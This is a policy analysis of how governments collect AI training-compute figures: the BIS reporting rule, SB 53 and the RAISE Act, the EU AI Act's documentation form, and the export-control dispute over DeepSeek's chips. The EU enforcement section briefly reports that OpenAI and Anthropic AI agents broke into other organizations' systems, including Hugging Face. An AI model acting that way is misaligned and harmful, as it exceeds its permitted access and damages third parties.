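| 16-bit | 101,000 | 147 MW | 29 |
| 8-bit | 51,000 | 73 MW | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 25,000 | 37 MW | 116 |

The last column assumes the training run itself uses 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that just meets the threshold on the 16-bit count would perform 10^26 operations in only one million seconds (10^26 ÷ 10^20), or 11.6 days.

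The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well. A cluster large enough to be reportable could complete a reportable training run in one to four months. A smaller cluster could also complete one, but more slowly. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, running at a third of their top speed, would have needed more than 14 months.

By the end of 2025 the cluster threshold was no longer high. Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Indiana campus was about nine times the threshold on the 8-bit count. The order had allowed for this kind of growth by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

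### The Commerce Department's proposal

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. The White House (2024) announced in January 2024 that agencies had used the act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department had sent a mandatory survey on January 26.

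The survey happened only once, and Commerce wanted regular reports. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, published a proposed rule for public comment in the Federal Register (2024). BIS justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defense industry. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI, and BIS argued that the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

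Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that it was working on or planned within six months. For example, a lab that in March was planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for August would have to notify BIS by April 15, because a notice due that day covered everything planned until October 15. BIS would then send questions, which the lab would have 30 days to answer. The lab would have 14 days to correct any answers BIS found incomplete and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

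BIS also settled some of the counting problems. Its proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, as two operations. A company that counted it as one could have presented a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25 and stayed under the threshold. The proposal excluded sparsity from cluster speeds but still didn't choose between 8 and 16 bits. It raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so a cluster spread over several buildings could have counted.

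The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing information it collects this way unless the president determines that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defense. The public and rival labs would therefore not have seen the reports.

### Was it legal?

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act exists for emergencies, that AI was not an emergency, and that open-ended reporting gave the government power over an industry where it lacked clear authority.

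This argument has some historical support. Bullock (2024) acknowledged in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of a single industry (including one of AI, in 1994). President George H. W. Bush had worried in 1992 that peacetime use of the section would intrude on private businesses. But Bullock thought the legal case against the rule was weak. The text of section 705 is broad, nothing in it requires a survey to end, and Congress has expanded the act's definition of "national defense" to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–2001.

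Bullock's reply is more convincing for the compute reports than for the safety tests. The amount of computing capacity in the country and its ownership are very close to what an industrial survey normally covers. Connecting a chatbot's red-team results to the defense industry's capacity takes a longer argument, which is why BIS spent pages on it.

The objection also lacked a likely plaintiff, because a lawsuit would probably have had to come from a lab that the rule covered, and Bullock found that none of these labs had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Bullock concluded that reporting would continue unless the next administration changed course.

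The rule's main weakness was political, as the administration's change of course showed. The Center for AI Policy had supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. A president could not have cancelled the requirement by signing an order if Congress had written it into law.

### Was it too much work?

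BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and would cover between zero and 15 of them. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the software association SIIA (2024) and the computer and internet association CCIA (2024) all called the estimate of hours too low. The Chamber pointed out that each report would need input from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them, forecast customer demand and handle legal matters. It wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports twice a year.

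They were probably right about the estimate, but it didn't make much difference. Even at ten times the official figure, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees to comply, and BIS described all the companies likely to be covered as well-resourced. GPT-4's final training run alone reportedly cost $63 million. Most of the work would have come from the questions on security and testing, since a company that runs a 100,000-chip cluster already knows its location and speed.

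The frequency of reports mattered more. A lab with a threshold-size cluster could finish a 10^26 run in about a month. If it reported annually on its plans for the next six months, it could plan, start and finish a run between reports. Reports twice a year would have closed that gap for planned runs, so BIS could have granted the milder request for twice-yearly reports with little loss of oversight. Some of the rule's supporters wanted faster reporting of unexpected developments. The AI policy think tank IAPS recommended extra reports on sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, and *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected model behavior.

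SIIA and CCIA also asked BIS to measure training compute the way the Frontier Model Forum recommends. That would have made reports more consistent, but the Forum lets developers leave out teacher models, so a lab could have kept a distilled model under the threshold however large its teacher was. BIS's proposed definition of training was much wider and included any process by which a model learns from data. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and wanted a list of exempt activities.

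In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) raised the narrower concern that the rule could put open-source models at a disadvantage, and asked BIS to adjust the reporting requirements for those models.

### Could someone steal the file?

All three trade groups worried about the security of the reports. They wanted BIS to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act already gave BIS strong grounds to refuse such requests.

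A confidentiality clause does not protect reports from hackers, however. BIS proposed to receive notices by ordinary email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password separately gives no protection once an intruder is in the inbox. It also asked BIS to use an isolated system with tight access controls and to collect as little information as possible. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS, in 2023.

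The harm from a theft of the reports would have depended on what was taken. A list of large clusters and their capacities would have been of modest use to a foreign government, which can find big data centers in satellite images. FLOP totals lose their value within a year or two. But the reports would also have described how each company protected its model weights, and the descriptions from every leading American lab together would have been a very attractive target for anyone planning to steal a model. The risk came mostly from asking for security details and compute figures in the same process.

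The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, suggested tiers of confidentiality in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), so that officials could share some information more widely than the rest. This would have suited the problem well, since BIS could have kept the security descriptions in a much more restricted system. Other supporters wanted BIS to collect or share more. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted a national registry of the type and number of chips in each American data center. IAPS wanted BIS to act as a clearing house that passed safety and security information to other organizations. Both ideas would have made the reports more useful, but they would also have created more information to steal, and IAPS's would have put it in more places.

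### What the government had when the duty ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which immediately halted the reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). They had been in effect until that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the repeal also stopped unfinished rulemaking, including the BIS proposal. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a second order a few days later directed officials to find anything done under Biden's order that hindered the new AI policy and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

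The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had therefore collected no quarterly reports under the proposed rule, only the answers to its January 2024 survey, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called a pilot. Almost no models had passed 10^26 operations by then, so the answers probably contained more about plans, clusters and safety tests than about finished runs above the threshold.

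The public learned almost nothing from the survey. Eight months after sending it, BIS gave the number of companies above its thresholds only as "between zero and 15". To show that few models exceeded 10^26, it cited Epoch AI's public estimates rather than its own data. Confidential reporting is meant to keep such data from the public, but it also kept people outside the government from judging whether the survey had been worth the effort. BIS could have published a total, such as the number of reportable clusters, without exposing any one company.

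### California and New York

State laws now cover some of what the federal rule covered. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

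SB 53 uses its training compute threshold only to decide which developers have duties, and doesn't require anyone to disclose the total. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk, include summaries of its risk assessments in its release reports, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

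New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same 10^26 figure. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have closed the gap that the Frontier Model Forum's method leaves open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. When the act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

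Under these laws, then, the public learns at most whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. A release report required by SB 53 shows that the model passed this threshold, but readers may not be able to tell whether a report was required, because labs voluntarily publish similar documents for smaller models. The threshold may also miss important models, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations.

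*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Newsom, called thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised policymakers to be ready to change the metric as well as the number. SB 53 includes a version of this advice. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it.

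### How the redactions work

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the information away, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose a lab's risk framework says the lab repeats its safety tests each time training compute grows fourfold, and gives the FLOP figure at each step. The lab could redact the figures as trade secrets and write that it had removed "commercially sensitive training details". Readers would still know the testing schedule, but they couldn't check whether the lab had followed it.

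*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined the California and New York bills shortly before they became law, along with similar bills in Michigan and Illinois. Hattingh thinks many kinds of information, including compute, could qualify as trade secrets. None of the four bills gave the state a way to contest a redaction. New York's let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the full document, but California's did not. A company could therefore redact a figure that was arguably a trade secret, and nobody would test the claim.

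Hattingh proposed barring companies from withholding trade secrets that the public needs in order to understand catastrophic risks, and letting attorneys general challenge redactions. For compute, the power to challenge redactions would probably do more. The first change might not cover a FLOP total, which is seldom essential to understanding a model's dangers. But a company that had to defend the redaction to an official would need to explain how a rival could use the number, and the GPT-4 leak suggests that rivals can often do little with it.

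The wording of these clauses may also limit what governments can require later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to federal regulators. It held that publishing the data would be a taking if the government had promised secrecy, but not if Monsanto had submitted the data after the law changed and the promise was gone. Hattingh worries that broad redaction rights encourage AI companies to expect secrecy, which would strengthen their case against a stricter law.

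The same reasoning applies to the 2024 federal survey. Companies answered it under a statute that promised confidentiality, so they could make the strongest version of Monsanto's argument if a later government tried to publish their answers. A new law that required publication from the start would be much easier to defend.

### The unpublished White House framework

The Trump administration returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes sections on cybersecurity and on the voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before release. The order encourages companies to give the government access to a model 30 days before its public release. An earlier outline asked for 90 days, according to Defense One (2026), and the administration dropped a more demanding draft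 two weeks before issuing the order, after industry complaints. The order forbids agencies to require licenses or advance approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that it relies on cooperation, while Biden's relied on compulsion.

The details are in a framework that the administration finished by August 1, 2026 and didn't publish. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release it. They argued that secrecy favors the biggest labs, which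 know what reviewers expect, while everyone else has to guess.

The administration may have good reasons to hide parts of the framework, such as the exact cyberattack tests that reviewers run, since knowing them could help a developer prepare a model to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, what a company should submit and how the government will protect that information. BIS published all of those in 2024, and the comments exposed faults, such as the use of email. Small developers have the most to gain from published rules, since they are the least likely to have staff in Washington who can ask about them.

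### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

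Their main tool is testing, not the reporting of compute. The regulator would still be likely to learn a good deal about compute along the way, and how much would depend on the bill:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company would have fewer federal requirements to document.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An official who can refuse approval is in a strong position to ask how the company trained it.
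- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could potentially check a training run against the company's own records, which BIS could not have done from a quarterly email.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A limit on compute alone would miss gains in algorithmic efficiency, though officials might be tempted to use one because they can count chips. Most of the act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

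*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an October 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. This comes closer to requiring labs to disclose how they allocate their research compute than anything in Biden's order, which required companies to report the size and location of their computing clusters.

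## The European Union's confidential compute reports

The European Union also collects compute figures in confidence, but under a statute, the AI Act, which only new legislation can repeal. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these companies took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

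Every covered company must keep technical documentation on its model. Annex XI of the Act, available from the Future of Life Institute, lists the required contents, including training compute ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company whose model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training must also notify the Commission.

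The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to keep the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

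### The notice above 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds and about half of GPT-4's leaked total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs that much computation in less than three days, so if the duty began only at the threshold, companies would often give notice after most of the training was over. The guidelines therefore expect companies to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. A company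 with a lower estimate has to keep counting, because any later training it does on the model adds to the same total.

The notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the company arrived at it. Unlike the American order, the EU rules don't require companies to report the location or speed of their clusters.

A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission strongly advises companies that do so to include other information relevant to the model's abilities, such as its architecture, parameter count and training techniques. A lab that contests the systemic-risk label may therefore reveal much more than one that accepts it. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's abilities or impact equivalent.

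### The documentation form, item by item

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may see each fact and how precise it must be. The table shows the items on compute and two others that help check them.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
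| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample inference task | FLOP, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
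| Methods for measuring these | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

The differences in precision matter a great deal. Take again the lab that used 100,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. National authorities would learn that training took one to three months and on the order of 10^26 FLOP, which reveals almost nothing about the lab's engineering. The AI Office would learn that it took 90 days, 9 million H100-days and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing chip-days by days gives 100,000 chips, and the utilization follows:

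3.1 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (9 × 10^6 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 40%

The lab may round its chip-days to one significant figure, so the true percentage could be anywhere from 38% to 43%, but the estimate is still close.

The AI Office can also check the FLOP total against the model's size and data. The guidelines use the same six-operations rule as Epoch AI, and give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. But the form collects the total number of parameters, not the number active at one time. For a mixture of experts with GPT-4's leaked figures, the rule would give about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times the leaked total. The AI Office would need details of the architecture for the check to work.

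The energy figure is a weaker check. Annex XI lets a company that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from compute, and such an estimate can't confirm the compute figure. Labs that rent their chips may also lack the necessary data. If they can't make an estimate without it, they can enter "N/A", but they must state what information is missing. The figure covers a single model's training, so it doesn't show how much electricity a particular data center uses. The EU has a separate energy database for data centers.

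A developer gives information from the completed form to the AI Office and national authorities only when the AI Office requests it, so national authorities must go through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. Companies that build on the model receive their items automatically. They can also request anything else they need to understand what the model can do, and the developer must normally provide it within 14 days. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI laws, says that developers must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

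The Commission may therefore never see a compute figure for a model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. For a larger model, the Commission automatically gets the FLOP total and the estimation method, but has to request the training time, chip-days and energy use.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code by August 2025. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form. Both must still comply with the Act, but they have to show it in some other way. Annex XI doesn't specify how precise a figure must be, so a company outside the Code has more room to argue for rounder numbers, at least in its documentation.

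### What the Commission counts

Companies can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model's design. The guidelines count every operation equally at any precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the reported total. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. The true total behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure is not very informative. The margin matters most near the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25.

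Labs must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples that a model writes). If a lab generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught its staff better methods. It can also leave out compute for publicly available synthetic data, so a lab close to the threshold could lower its count by publishing its data.

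The biggest change from the Commission's draft is that the final guidelines no longer count the training of teacher models toward a distilled model's compute. Suppose a lab trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 6 × 10^24 to generate private data with it and 2 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's official total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would make the total almost forty times as large.

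The teacher model would need its own notice if the lab offered it in the EU. It is less clear whether it would need one if the lab kept it in-house. The guidelines treat a model as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product, and training the product's model could arguably be one of them. The Commission would do well to settle this, because labs have reason to keep their strongest models private while selling cheaper ones distilled from them.

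### Modified models and the cost of not knowing

A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The company's duties then cover only the changes it made, although it must notify the Commission if the original posed systemic risk.

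But the adapting company may not know the original model's training compute, and the documentation form doesn't entitle it to that figure. If it can't estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the limit in the example. A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on its adaptation would then have a frontier developer's duties only because the original developer kept its training compute secret.

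The Commission expects few adaptations to reach the limit at present, so the problem probably affects hardly anyone yet. The Commission could fix most of it by telling these companies the order of magnitude of the original model's compute, which national authorities can already request. A company that knew the original took at least 10^26 FLOP would know that its own limit was at least 3.3 × 10^25.

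### Article 78 and what the public gets

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives information under these rules to keep it confidential, especially intellectual property and trade secrets, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it. Because of this, and because the AI Office receives most figures only if it asks for them, a hacker should find less to steal than in a permanent file of quarterly reports. Some risk remains, because the chip-days and FLOP totals of several labs, stolen together, would reveal how efficiently each one runs its clusters.

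The public gets much less information. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list doesn't have to include FLOP totals, and readers can't be sure from it whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can add smaller models and accept a company's case for leaving out a larger one. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the rest of their documentation.

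### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk and to have their documentation ready. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies by September 1. These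 requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions were about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She didn't mention training compute, though the Office may have asked about it. The Commission didn't name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers didn't get a request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

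In October Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of whose AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. But the episode shows an advantage of a legal power to demand information, since officials could ask for more when they found the voluntary disclosures inadequate.

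Lawmakers also amended the Act in 2026, through a package called the AI Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but national governments were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their point of contact for enforcing the Act. For some time, few national authorities may read the less detailed figures that the form reserves for them.

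### Who can check the figures

The arrangement does well at its narrowest aim, letting a regulator learn the size of a training run, often before it starts, without revealing it to rivals. Biden's executive order took the same approach, but the EU version requires labs to report less by default and has a firmer legal basis.

It is much less clear that the regulator can tell whether a number is right. The company chooses the method and makes the estimate, and the AI Office's power to test a model doesn't help much, since the Office can't work out from a model's answers how much compute went into it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research center, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs. The form's cross-checks would expose a careless report, but not one in which the company understated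 its chip-days, data and FLOP by the same proportion.

The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and it may be more useful for finding undeclared training runs than any calculation. Outside estimates could also reveal a gross understatement of compute, but they are too uncertain to settle cases near the threshold. Following up on tips and estimates takes staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

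Outsiders have even less information for judging the Commission. A list of models doesn't show whether officials questioned any of the figures behind it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission declined in September to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, though that is hardly a trade secret once a company sells them. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Whether or not his complaint is fair, the public can't judge how closely the AI Office watches the labs without some account of what it does with its information.

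*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a division that would help, in which developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors. The paper covers models that labs use internally, and it recommends disclosing the share of internal inference that goes to them, among other figures. The EU form has no field for how a lab allocates its compute, so the AI Office would have to request that information separately.

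The Commission already lets national authorities see the order of magnitude of a model's training compute. It could publish that figure beside each name on the public list, which would give forecasters each total to within a factor of ten. Rivals would learn roughly how efficient a lab's methods were, but they couldn't calculate its utilization or tell a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 8 × 10^26. The Commission could also publish how many notices it receives and checks each year without revealing anything about any one company.

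## Export controls and the dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The EU's AI Office can demand figures from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. American export-control officials have a harder job, because many of the chips they most want to count are held by Chinese companies with good reasons not to answer. The best-known dispute over a Chinese company's chips concerns DeepSeek, the lab behind the V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek published an unusually precise account of one training run, and outsiders have argued ever since about how many chips it has in total.

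### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license from BIS to send the fastest American AI chips to China, and BIS rarely grants one. It sets the limits by performance, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them. The first limits applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, kept fast links but was much slower at arithmetic.

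| Chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Status for buyers in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1 | 900 | License needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 1 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 900 | Legal without a license until April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | 900 | Licenses considered case by case |
| B200 | about 2.5 | 1,800 | License needed, none reported |

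The first four chips are from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 is from the next one, Blackwell. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under license, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The controls apply mainly when a chip is exported. After that, a buyer in a third country can resell it, and a server with eight H100s fits on a pallet. A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to use. To enforce the controls, officials need to know who bought a chip, where it is now and who is using it. Export paperwork reliably records only the buyer, provided the buyer told the truth.

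### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it described training the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and gave the chip-hours for each stage: 2,664,000 for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage. The rest is simple arithmetic:

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 chip-hours

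2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

The $5.6 million is an estimate based on an assumed rental price of $2, not an amount DeepSeek paid. Buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the compute for V3's R1-type teacher model.

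The numbers hold up well against outside checks. V3 is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at 35% of their top 16-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a slightly different formula and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, but anyone can verify the parameter count by downloading the model.

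DeepSeek revealed that its chip utilization was ordinary. It used fewer chip-hours because training V3 took fewer operations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours to train and performed similarly or worse. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 and about 11 times as many FLOP.

DeepSeek published R1's cost in September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*. It reported 147,000 H800-hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. Some headlines presented this as the price of building a leading reasoning model, but R1 starts from V3, and the two runs together come to about $5.9 million. Adding R1 raises V3's total by only 5%. This doesn't show how much leaving R1 out of that total mattered, because the published figure is for the finished R1, and DeepSeek may have used an earlier version to teach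 V3.

In the same material, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which confirmed that it had more chips than the 2,048 H800s. Owning A100s did not imply smuggling, since High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 of them before the controls began.

### Fifty thousand of which chip?

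In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. A few days later SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published GPT-4's details, gave the same number, but for several types of Hopper chip. It believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, some of them still on order.

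On the 8-bit measure, 30,000 H20s equal only about 4,500 H100s, so SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to around 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of what Wang's version implied. H20s have fast memory, which makes them more useful for serving customers than this measure suggests. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million figure.

The estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's report. A lab with 20,000 H800s and H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for some 60 runs of V3's size. Labs also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they often split their chips between sites that can't easily work together on one run. DeepSeek must have had at least the 2,048 chips it reported, but that figure is almost no help in estimating the most it could have had.

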